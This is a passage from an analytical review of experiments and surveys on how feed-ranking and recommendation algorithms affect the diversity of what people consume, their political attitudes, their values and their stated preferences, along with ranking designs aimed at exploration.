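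In this experiment, varied recommendations made people better informed about a genre and more willing to explore it. This is evidence that recommendations can widen people's horizons, at least by adding to what they know of. It is much less clear that participants came to appreciate the music more, though listening for a few minutes a day over four weeks may not be enough. The researchers also gave everyone in a group the same tracks and paid them to listen attentively, whereas a commercial feed would have to hold the attention of users who could swipe away after three seconds.

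### What each experiment compared

| Experiment | Comparison | Duration | Individual diversity | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalised podcasts against popular ones | Two weeks | Lower | Higher |
| *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* | An improving personalised recommender against a frozen one | 60 days | More titles, but variety of kinds not measured | Slightly higher |
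| Luo and colleagues | The usual ranking with and without one boosted video | Eight days, then eight weeks of follow-up | Not measured | Not measured |
| Porcaro and colleagues | Twenty genres against one | Four weeks of music in a twelve-week study | Set by the researchers | Not measured |

On Spotify and Netflix, the control groups' recommendations included a larger share of hits, so personalising recommendations, or personalising them better, spread attention over more items. A list of hits also tends to be mixed because it has to suit everyone in a large group. This would explain why individuals who got such a list listened to a wider range of categories.

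The result can differ if the control group has no recommender. Holtz and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which introducing a recommender left individual diversity the same or somewhat higher and reduced collective diversity. They attribute the contrast with their own results to differences in the setting, the algorithm and the measure of diversity. The choice of control group may also matter, since the diversity paradox can arise when people who used to choose for themselves all get the same few recommendations. Holtz and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Claussen and colleagues on a news website, in which personalisation made individuals' reading less diverse, even in parts of the site that were not personalised.

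Whether recommendation narrows what people consume therefore depends on what they would consume without it. A personalised shelf may narrow Ruth's listening if she would otherwise choose from the chart of popular podcasts, but may broaden it if she would otherwise replay the same cello suites. A platform that wanted to broaden her listening could choose variety directly, as Porcaro and colleagues did, though this might not improve its usual measures of success.

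### From sixty days to several years

A short trial can produce the same result whether the effect later grows, stays the same or disappears. Suppose a trial finds that a feed makes people's viewing 0.5 per cent less varied after 60 days. If the same proportional loss recurred every 60 days, viewing would be about 14 per cent less varied after five years. If people adjusted once and then stopped changing, the loss would still be 0.5 per cent. If they grew bored and looked elsewhere, the loss might be zero. The mathematical models of changing tastes include examples of each pattern.

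Tracking an effect over the course of a trial helps only a little in telling whether people are changing. In the 60-day Netflix trial, the effects on engagement were stable or growing. But engineers kept improving the software during the trial, so a growing effect might have come from those improvements rather than from gradual changes in people.

Even a much longer trial of this type would miss some long-term effects. If personalisation makes moderately popular programmes more profitable, studios may produce more of them. Both groups choose from the same catalogue, so both would see the new programmes, and comparing the groups would not reveal the change. The software can also carry effects from one group to the other. On the video platform, the responses of boosted users may have improved recommendations for the control group too, which would mean the true effect was larger than the measured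 one.

Companies also have little reason to keep a control group on a version they know is worse. Spotify gave the personalised podcast shelf to all its users within weeks of the trial. Yet companies could run longer comparisons with methods they already use. Netflix regularly withholds improvements from a small fraction of its members, and in 2019 Spotify kept some randomly chosen users out of all its experiments on the Home screen. A company could keep such a group on a less personalised feed for several years and, every few months, compare what its members and other users watch and what they choose when shown the same mixed list.

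## Experiments on attitudes and values

Several large experiments have randomly changed people's feeds and then surveyed them, mostly about politics. They measured attitudes, which are judgements about particular things, such as a politician or a minimum-wage law. An attitude can change while the person's values stay the same. For example, someone might turn against the minimum wage after a video persuades them that it destroys jobs, but still care about the poor as much as before.

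### How psychologists measure values

The most widely used measure of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schwartz first identified ten basic values by surveying 9,140 students and teachers in twenty countries with a 56-item questionnaire, and that a later version has 57 items and distinguishes nineteen values.

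Schwartz's original ten values include achievement, hedonism, tradition and benevolence (concern for the people one is close to). Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as benevolence and power, far apart. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, explain that values can change in how much importance people give them or in how people rank them against each other.

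Averages can hide such changes. If Ruth comes to care more about achievement and less about benevolence, while her neighbour shifts the opposite way by the same amount, their average stays the same. Personalised feeds might well push people in different directions, so an experiment that compared only group averages could miss large changes in individuals.

The timing of a questionnaire can also affect its results. A song or film can bring hedonism to mind and make people rate it as more important for a while. If Ruth fills in a questionnaire straight after an hour of scrolling, her answers might reflect what the feed has just reminded her of rather than a lasting change in her values.

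Some research on feeds uses Schwartz's values but doesn't test whether a feed changes its users' values. Epstein and colleagues asked 1,079 people which values they saw in 5,211 posts, and found little agreement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses people's questionnaire answers to rank posts.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. The experiment had 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs.

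IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by a research institute at George Washington University, reports that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. But over three months, the change did not significantly affect their political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party).

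The chronological feed changed many things at once, and some of their effects may have cancelled out. For example, more untrustworthy content might have made people more hostile, while less incivility might have made them less hostile.

A second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), cut the amount of content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarisation, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. This is good evidence that seeing moderately more varied political content does not by itself change people's views within a few months.

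The Meta experiments are weaker evidence about small effects that build up over time. They could detect changes in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarisation in America grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 a year, so an effect too small to detect could match a year of that growth.

Both experiments also removed the ranked feed from people who had already used one, often for years. If the feed had its main effect early on, removing it in 2020 might have been too late to reveal that effect.

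### Slanted video recommendations

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, each person began with a video chosen by the researchers and then picked from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. For half of the participants, two recommendations agreed with the video they had just seen and two disagreed. For the others, three agreed and one disagreed. Participants answered questions about the policy about a week before and immediately afterwards, and their answers were scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

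Among the videos people chose, the slanted recommendations raised the share that were liberal by 6 percentage points for liberals and lowered it by 12 for conservatives. Participants' attitudes hardly changed. In one of the minimum-wage experiments, conservatives with slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 more conservative than those with balanced ones, and moderates who began with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. For comparison, attitudes would shift by 0.04 if 16 per cent of people moved one step on every five-point question. Most other differences were indistinguishable from zero.

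The experiments could have detected larger changes. Among moderates, whether the assigned opening video was liberal or conservative had an estimated effect two or three times as large as the smallest recommendation effect the researchers could reliably detect. That single video therefore seems to have influenced moderates more than the slant of the later recommendations did.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues had to construct such sequences themselves, because in the real recommendations they collected, extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones. They again found no substantial effect on attitudes.

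People watched for an average of 23 minutes, much longer than the median exposure of 101 seconds that Liu and colleagues found when they reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal. But 23 minutes is very short compared with years of daily use, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, susceptible group.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

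A feed's effect may depend more on how hostile its posts are than on which side they come from. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X without the company's help. They asked 1,256 Democrats and Republicans to install a browser extension that could rearrange their "For You" feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

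After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed the feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants, who saw 91 per cent fewer such posts than the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.11-degree difference to three years of the long-term growth in American partisan hostility. The comparison makes the effect sound large partly because that hostility grows slowly. The 2.11-degree estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, or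 about two months to nearly six years of that growth.

The experiment gives good evidence that a feed's content can affect how people feel about their opponents within days. Few participants seem to have guessed what the researchers were doing, since 74 per cent noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X. But the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

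The effect on emotions faded quickly. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, but when asked about the whole week, the groups did not differ significantly in the emotions they reported. Milli and colleagues found a similar immediate reaction when they asked people how they felt after each tweet. Tweets selected by Twitter's ranking left readers with a worse view of their political opponents than tweets from a chronological feed did. It is unclear whether such reactions add up to a lasting change of attitude.

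### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Most experiments on ranking start with people who already have a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also studied people who didn't. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, so the study could test the effects of both switching the algorithm off and switching it on.

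Switching the algorithm on made people's political opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off changed the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. An equal and opposite effect is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because the comparison for switching off involved 3,759 people and the one for switching on involved 1,206.

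The table gives average answers at the end of the experiment.

| Feed before | Feed during | Prioritised issues important to Republicans | Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | Held anti-Zelensky views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
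| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Only certain attitudes changed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with, how they felt about the other party or how satisfied they were with their lives. The effects seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

Switching the algorithm off did nothing, perhaps because the algorithm had already changed these users' views and the change lasted, or perhaps because it had never influenced them. The table somewhat supports the first explanation, because after seven weeks the people new to the algorithmic feed gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along. But users had chosen their original feeds, and the two groups differed in age, education and race. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found an effect only when the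 algorithm was switched on. They could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone to pick the chronological feed and also to react differently to new content.

### Followed accounts and lock-in

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain why the algorithm's effects persist. Posts from political activists appeared 27 per cent more often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account at the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed.

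Following an account also affects the chronological feed. For users whom the researchers had moved to the algorithm, that feed would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than for those who had stayed off it. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed. If the algorithm leads someone to follow a political commentator, his posts will still appear when she returns to a chronological feed.

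This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of the asymmetry it accounts for, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to follow particular accounts. Some people may have changed their minds because of posts in the algorithmic feed and then followed accounts that suited their new opinions. Following those accounts would then be a result of the change and not necessarily what sustained it.

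The asymmetry is the closest evidence of lock-in from these experiments. But nobody observed the same people switch the algorithm on, change their views and then keep their new views after switching it off. Researchers could test this by giving people the algorithmic feed for seven weeks and then returning them to the chronological one, with the original list of followed accounts restored for a randomly chosen half. If only that half went back to their earlier opinions, changes to the list would explain why the other half did not.

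Such a result would be less worrying than a permanent change of mind, because people can unfollow accounts. But someone whose views had moved towards those of the accounts might see no reason to unfollow them.

### The missing experiment on values

No published experiment on recommender systems seems to have measured people's basic values, life goals or sense of meaning over several months. The X experiment comes closest with its measure of life satisfaction, but people can be satisfied with their lives without finding them meaningful. Studies such as *Personal values clusters and their associations to social media behaviors* report only correlations between people's values and their use of social media.

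Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments on deliberately changing people's values, most of them with university students, and concluded that values can change in response to an intervention. But seven measured values only after the intervention, and sixteen measured them before and after with no later follow-up. One measured them again after four weeks, and another after three months. There is therefore little evidence that even deliberate interventions have lasting effects.

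Psychologists have reason to expect values to be stable, because people are usually satisfied with their values and tend to remember events that fit them and reinterpret events that don't. But Russo and colleagues write that lasting change is more likely when its cause is gradual and repeated. A daily feed meets both conditions. Russo and colleagues also report that values change most in adolescence, when people are forming their identities, and less from young adulthood on. A study of fifteen-year-olds would therefore have the best chance of detecting an effect, though it would need a good control group because their values would be changing anyway.

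Researchers who work without the platforms have difficulty keeping people in long experiments. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit through a browser extension. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 45 per cent removed it within a week. Those who remain after several months may be unusually patient, or may like the new feed more than most people would.

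### Effects on what people post

Experiments on social media can miss changes in what people post, just as the Netflix trial could not detect changes in what studios make. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking by engagement rewards some messages and teaches users which ones spread. Over time, this changes what is available to everyone. The information supply as a whole could therefore be seriously harmed even if the effects on individual beliefs are small or mixed.

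An ordinary experiment would understate the harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 per cent of all posts are hostile, and ranking doubles their share of people's feeds to 20 per cent. People who post notice that hostile posts get attention and write more of them, and after two years 20 per cent of all posts are hostile. Ranking still doubles their share, so they now make up 40 per cent of ranked feeds. A researcher who then moves half of the users to a chronological feed will find 40 per cent hostile posts in the ranked feeds and 20 per cent in the chronological ones, a difference of 20 points. Without ranking, both groups would have seen 10 per cent. The true effect is therefore 30 points for people with ranked feeds and 10 points for the control group.

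Milli and colleagues likewise note that the experiment by Guess and colleagues could not capture how ranking affects what users post. To measure that effect, a platform would have to change the feed for whole communities that have little contact with one another and compare what their members post. When an extension rearranges one person's feed, everyone else still posts for an audience with the usual ranking.

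Clementson's argument is convincing as a criticism of what the experiments measure, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. People also get likes and replies on a chronological feed, so some of the incentive to provoke would exist without ranking. Hostility also may not always increase engagement. It did for some American politicians, but in an exploratory analysis Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts in general got more than non-political ones. If that pattern is common, ranking by engagement would encourage people to post about politics without giving them a particular reason to be hostile.

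## What users say about their feeds

Researchers have to ask Ruth whether she endorses her desire for animal clips, because an hour of watching them looks the same in her click log whether she was resting after a long day or breaking a resolution.

### Who prefers the algorithm

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 survey in which 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, more preferred algorithmic feeds (44 per cent) than chronological ones (38 per cent).

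The format of the question matters because people can approve of both kinds of feed. YouGov's earlier questionnaire, *Social Media Preferences*, described an algorithmic feed as one that considers the user's interests and behaviour, the popularity of posts and engagement with them. People rated each kind of feed separately, and YouGov reported that 76 per cent called chronological feeds a good idea and 48 per cent said the same of algorithmic ones. At least 24 per cent must have approved of both, so a preference for chronological feeds need not mean hostility to algorithms. Algorithmic feeds also vary widely in design. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes a test on the social network Bluesky in which an algorithm that played down extreme users increased people's enjoyment of the platform.

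The heavy users' answers have two obvious explanations, and both predict the same percentages. People who like algorithmic feeds may spend more time on social media because the feeds suit them. Or heavy use may change what people want. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian news report on the survey, interprets the figures the second way, saying that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it.

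Age complicates the comparison further. In an earlier YouGov survey, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51 per cent to 30, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57 per cent to 16. If preferences depended on age alone, a group in which three quarters of people were under 30 would favour algorithmic feeds by about 42 per cent to 37, close to the figures for the heaviest users. It seems unlikely that so many of the heaviest users are under 30, so age probably explains only part of the difference.

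Only 38 per cent of under-30s had preferred algorithmic feeds in March 2023. Young people may have grown used to these feeds, but the feeds also changed in the meantime, and some of the people in that age group had since turned 30.

A single survey cannot settle whether exposure to a feed creates a preference for it, because it records each person's view only once. An experiment like the one that switched on X's algorithm could provide better evidence if researchers asked all participants at the end which feed they wanted to keep. Even if exposure does create the preference, it might be an acquired taste, like Ruth's love of Bartók, or an adaptive preference, like the fox's contempt for the grapes.

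### Asking about individual tweets

Milli and colleagues asked people about particular tweets instead of feeds in general. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered yes, no or indifferent to whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

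Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, but they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. If half of all answers were yes and half no, that would be roughly three more yeses per hundred tweets overall and nine fewer for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform, so it increased use while giving people only slightly more of what they said they wanted overall, and less of it in politics.

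The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and answering questions about some twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. A bigger limitation for studying long-term change is that, as in the Meta experiments, they were already users, so their answers would reflect any earlier influence on their tastes. That influence could also have affected the chronological feed, through the accounts they followed.

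Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's tweets by that person's answers, to see what a feed based on stated wishes would contain. The top ten tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, mostly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents stayed about the same.

### Replies and values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined why the feeds of the 715 surveyed X users favoured posts at odds with their values. They used feeds collected in the autumn of 2024 and had a language model judge which values the posts expressed. They then correlated each person's own ranking of Schwartz's values with several other rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match exactly, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that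 one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users thought it promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (a correlation of 0.30), so the mismatch arose when the algorithm selected from those posts. In a replication, the values the algorithm promoted again correlated negatively with users' own values among Democrats (−0.20), but the correlation was slightly positive among Republicans (0.04).

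Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue, and the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that platforms mistake anger for a desire to see more. If they are right, a Democrat who argues with a conservative post would get more such posts and argue with those too.

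The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable labels, from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8 per cent) were replies. They also observed the feed without changing it, as Epstein acknowledged in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, partly confirmed the explanation in response to the study, writing that angry replies had been bringing people more "ragebait". Bier added that X had greatly reduced it in July 2026 by multiplying the weight on replies to friends' posts by fifteen. Bier gave no data, but the 2024 results may no longer describe X after this change.

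The second row of the table shows that users, on average, thought the algorithm leaned slightly towards their values when it actually leaned slightly away from them. Surveys can therefore give a wrong picture of how well a feed serves users' values, even when users know what those values are.

### How young users explain the gap

Kim and colleagues looked for young people who engaged with posts they did not endorse. They gave volunteers one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. The volunteers then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. Anyone who engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of post at most one coin counted as having a gap between behaviour and stated wishes.

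By this test, 34 of the 38 volunteers who met the other criteria had a gap. That figure is less striking than it sounds, because ten coins across eight posts averages 1.25 per post, which makes a single coin close to an average rating and hardly a rejection.

One participant described liking a conspiracy post and then being shown many similar ones. Another complained that the platform pushed popular posts regardless of what users wanted. The most satisfied people also felt the most in control, and one of them wrote, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content". Control may make people more satisfied, or people who like their feed may believe they shaped it themselves. Given how far X's users misjudged their feeds, a feeling of control is weak evidence of actual control.

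In the interviews, participants designed an ideal news feed for an imagined young person. They filled it with trustworthy sources and kept the mix of political views about as even as in a feed ranked by popularity. Milli and colleagues instead sorted tweets by what people wanted for themselves, which removed much of the content from the other political side. The difference may come from the samples or the posts, but it may also reflect the question asked, since people can think a good feed includes opposing views and still not want to read them.

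These accounts describe how people feel about their feeds now, not how their interests have developed. No published study seems to have asked the same users every few months, for years, what they care about and whether they are glad about any change.

### Using an app and wishing it did not exist

Dissatisfied users can have good reasons to stay. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024) with American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They offered the students real money because people may express regrets in a survey that they would not pay to act on.

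The researchers found the smallest payment each student would accept to leave the app for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer drew the actual offer at random, so students gained nothing by overstating their price. On average, they wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. The averages fell to $39 and $37 if the researchers also asked the other participating students at their university to leave for payment.

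Each student then considered having all the participating students, themselves included, leave the app. The average student would now pay $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. About 60 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users would pay something.

These answers are consistent. Suppose Ruth's niece, a student, values three situations as follows.

| Situation | Worth to her |
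|---|---|
| Nobody has the app | $0 |
| Everyone has it, including her | −$10 |
| Everyone has it except her | −$60 |

Suppose a user would need at least $50 to leave an app on her own, because she would miss what her friends are doing, but would pay up to $10 for everyone to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. She can be in one without having a weak will or conflicting desires, and she may fully endorse her decision to use the app given that her friends are on it.

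Students who preferred a world without the app most often said they still used it because they feared missing out. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, where being the only non-user matters much less. Students valued map apps positively even when the choice covered everybody, so the results for TikTok and Instagram do not just reflect a dislike of technology companies or an oddity of the method.

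The percentages probably do not apply to all students. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the apps more. In answer to a hypothetical question, 57 per cent of the Instagram users who agreed to take part said they preferred a world without Instagram, as did a smaller but still large share (39 per cent) of those who refused.

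The study concerns whole platforms, and their recommendation algorithms may have little to do with the trap. If Instagram switched to a chronological feed, someone who left would still miss her friends' posts. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy paper on the research, argues for restricting designs and algorithms that worsen the fear of missing out, but the experiment did not compare designs. The experiment does show that heavy use of an app, or a high price for giving it up, doesn't prove that people are glad it exists.

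### What people cannot report

People often remember gradual change poorly. In the X experiment on hostile posts, the effect on anger showed up in surveys inside the feed but not in answers about the whole week. If people can lose track of such a difference within a week, Ruth is unlikely to remember accurately how much she enjoyed cello lessons two years ago. She may assume that she always felt as she does now, and a survey that relied on her memory would then miss the change.

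People also have motives to slant their answers. After watching animal clips on hundreds of evenings, Ruth has some reason to say that they relax her, since otherwise she would have to admit that she wasted the time. Others may exaggerate their regret because wanting serious news sounds better than wanting gossip. Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a feed for someone else partly to reduce this second bias. Attaching money to people's choices helps with both biases, but only for choices that researchers can actually offer, which excludes how Ruth spent the last two years.

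People can judge only what they have seen, even if they are honest and remember it perfectly. Milli and colleagues point out that their participants might have welcomed civil tweets from political opponents, but that few such tweets may have been among the twenty or so available. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of those twenty.

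## Changing what the ranking aims at

A platform can rank items for goals besides engagement, such as showing users unfamiliar items, getting good survey answers or favouring posts that express certain values. Researchers have tested several of these goals on live platforms, mostly by measuring what people watched or how they felt about political opponents.

### Exploration on live platforms

The simplest kind of exploration reserves some places in the feed for items with little or no record of how users respond to them. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, using a short-video platform with billions of users. They split both the users and the videos into groups, so that videos made popular by exploration could not reach the control group.

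A new or little-watched video lost its reserved place once it had received enough positive responses, and only later responses counted towards the result. About 50 per cent more videos reached 10,000 positive responses within three months in the exploring group than in the control group. The increase was similar for videos reaching one million and ten million responses, so exploration found future hits as well as niche videos.

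That is good for creators, but its value to viewers is less direct. In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The more they hid, the more the number of satisfied daily users fell, and the fall grew over time. They estimated satisfaction with a model that predicts survey answers. From these results, they hypothesize that a larger pool of discoverable videos would make users more satisfied.

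They also tried a method that gives an item a better chance of ranking highly when the system is less certain about it. Suppose the system predicts a 60 per cent chance that Ruth will finish a dog clip, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 50 per cent chance that she will finish a clip of Georgian choral singing, with a standard deviation of 10. It draws a random number from each distribution and ranks the clips by those numbers, so the choral clip ranks above the dog clip about 16 per cent of the time. Over six weeks, this kind of ranking increased the number of topics that users responded to positively by 1.25 per cent.

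If Ruth skips several choir videos, the prediction might fall to 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 5. The choir would then win about once in 10,000 draws. The system has determined whether she likes choral singing now, but a listener may need ten hearings to enjoy Bartók. Exploration of this kind helps people discover things that suit their existing tastes, but does much less to help them acquire new ones.

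Su and colleagues note that exploration, which means recommending items the system is less sure users will like, often lowers engagement in the short term. *PIE* (2023) describes a trial that isolates this drop in engagement by showing one group exploratory videos without letting the recommender learn from the responses. Overall, exploration increased the number of strong connections between users and creators, including creators who were new to those users.

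### Suggestions from language models

Exploration methods that learn only from past behaviour have trouble proposing an interest that few similar users share. Language models can draw on general knowledge instead. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that staff at YouTube and Google DeepMind built for a short-video platform. One language model takes two of a user's interests and proposes new ones. Another, trained on how users responded to earlier proposals, picks the most promising. For someone who watches videos about photography and dogs, the second model ranks wildlife documentaries above boats.

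The researchers had first tried to train a single model to be both original and popular, but it learned to suggest "cat", "BTS" and "toys" repeatedly because these scored well. When they used separate models for the two goals, the system recommended a larger share of unfamiliar interests than any production method they compared it with. People also engaged with more topics and finished more of the recommended videos than with the proposing model alone.

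The gains can be tiny, though. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues report a Google trial in which a language model summarised each user's interests and suggested related new ones. After more than 30 days, users were engaging with 0.04 per cent more topics. If the average user engages with ten topics, that is one extra topic for every 250 users.

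The usual ranking may have limited the effect. The language model only nominated candidates, which then competed with everything else, and videos from new interests appeared 40.91 per cent less often than videos from known ones. When they did appear, users were 13.6 per cent more likely to watch them. The researchers conclude that the ranking undervalues new interests. They may be right, but the ranking let through only the videos from new interests that it rated highly, and these may have been unusually good. The researchers could settle the matter by showing users a random selection of both kinds.

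The researchers used a small language model because running a larger one for billions of users would have been too slow and expensive. The small model's suggestions were less inventive than the larger one's.

Such schemes may not always reduce revenue, though this is a common objection to them. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (2025) reports that a system for surprising but relevant recommendations raised the share of such recommendations in what users saw by 5.7 per cent without much effect on overall revenue. In longer trials, the volume of transactions rose by 0.98 per cent. Shoppers may simply have bought more kinds of things, which a company has good reason to encourage but which need not broaden anyone's interests in the sense that philosophers care about.

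### A varied list and an unchanged horizon

Platforms usually measure variety by how much items differ from one another, but whether they widen Ruth's horizon depends on how much they differ from what she already knows. Here are two lists of ten videos, scored with Shannon entropy, which Holtz and colleagues used for podcasts.

| List | Contents | Entropy | Subjects new to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
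| Monday | One video on each of ten subjects she has followed for years | 2.30 | 0 |
| Tuesday | Seven animal clips, two cello lessons, one video of Georgian choral singing | 0.80 | 1 |

Monday's list has the highest possible score for ten videos and might be excellent, but it contains nothing that could widen her horizon. Tuesday's list is much less varied, but it includes a choir video that could. She would still have to watch it, perhaps several times, before she could appreciate it. To widen horizons, a platform would therefore have to record which subjects are new to each person, show those subjects again after a lukewarm first response, and check months later whether any had become a lasting interest. In its persona trial, Google did count people with several lasting topics, and found 0.03 per cent more of them.

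Some designs already account for more than differences between items. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a trial on YouTube that balanced the homepage between two reasons for visiting, to explore and to find something familiar. Ruth may want the choir on Sunday morning and the dog after work, and this approach allows for that, but it still relies on the system's guess about which she wants.

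### Whether better prediction is enough

Some might argue that changing the ranking's aim is unnecessary because better prediction already broadens viewing. At Netflix, improvements to the recommender moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. *NEXT* (2026) reports a trial on a short-video platform with about 100 million users, in which extra recommendations came from a model that reasons about the content of videos. Watch time rose by 0.53 per cent and the number of distinct videos people saw by 0.51 per cent. These increases are almost the same, so people may have seen more videos just because they watched for longer.

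Simulations are less encouraging. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) repeatedly retrained eight personalised recommenders on the choices of simulated users. In each round, users picked one item at random from a list of thirty. Collective diversity fell over time with nearly all the recommenders, and some of the most accurate ones covered the smallest part of the catalogue.

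The Netflix and simulation results are compatible. Netflix compared successive versions of one system, whereas the simulation compared different methods, and a method can be accurate by recommending safe, fairly popular items. Unlike Netflix subscribers, simulated users who choose at random also can't reject a poor list.

Holzleitner and colleagues then re-ranked the lists to include more unpopular items, or to match the popularity of each user's past choices. The improvement lasted on a large set of film ratings, but only when re-ranking had a weight of 0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a dataset with far fewer ratings per item, even those weights sometimes had little effect. A platform that wants lasting variety may therefore have to give up much predicted accuracy, and light re-ranking could have no visible effect.

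### Survey answers and quality ratings

Exploration changes which items users are shown, but the platform may still judge those items by engagement. It could instead rank items partly by predicted survey answers, which may reflect what people think is worth their time better than clicks do.

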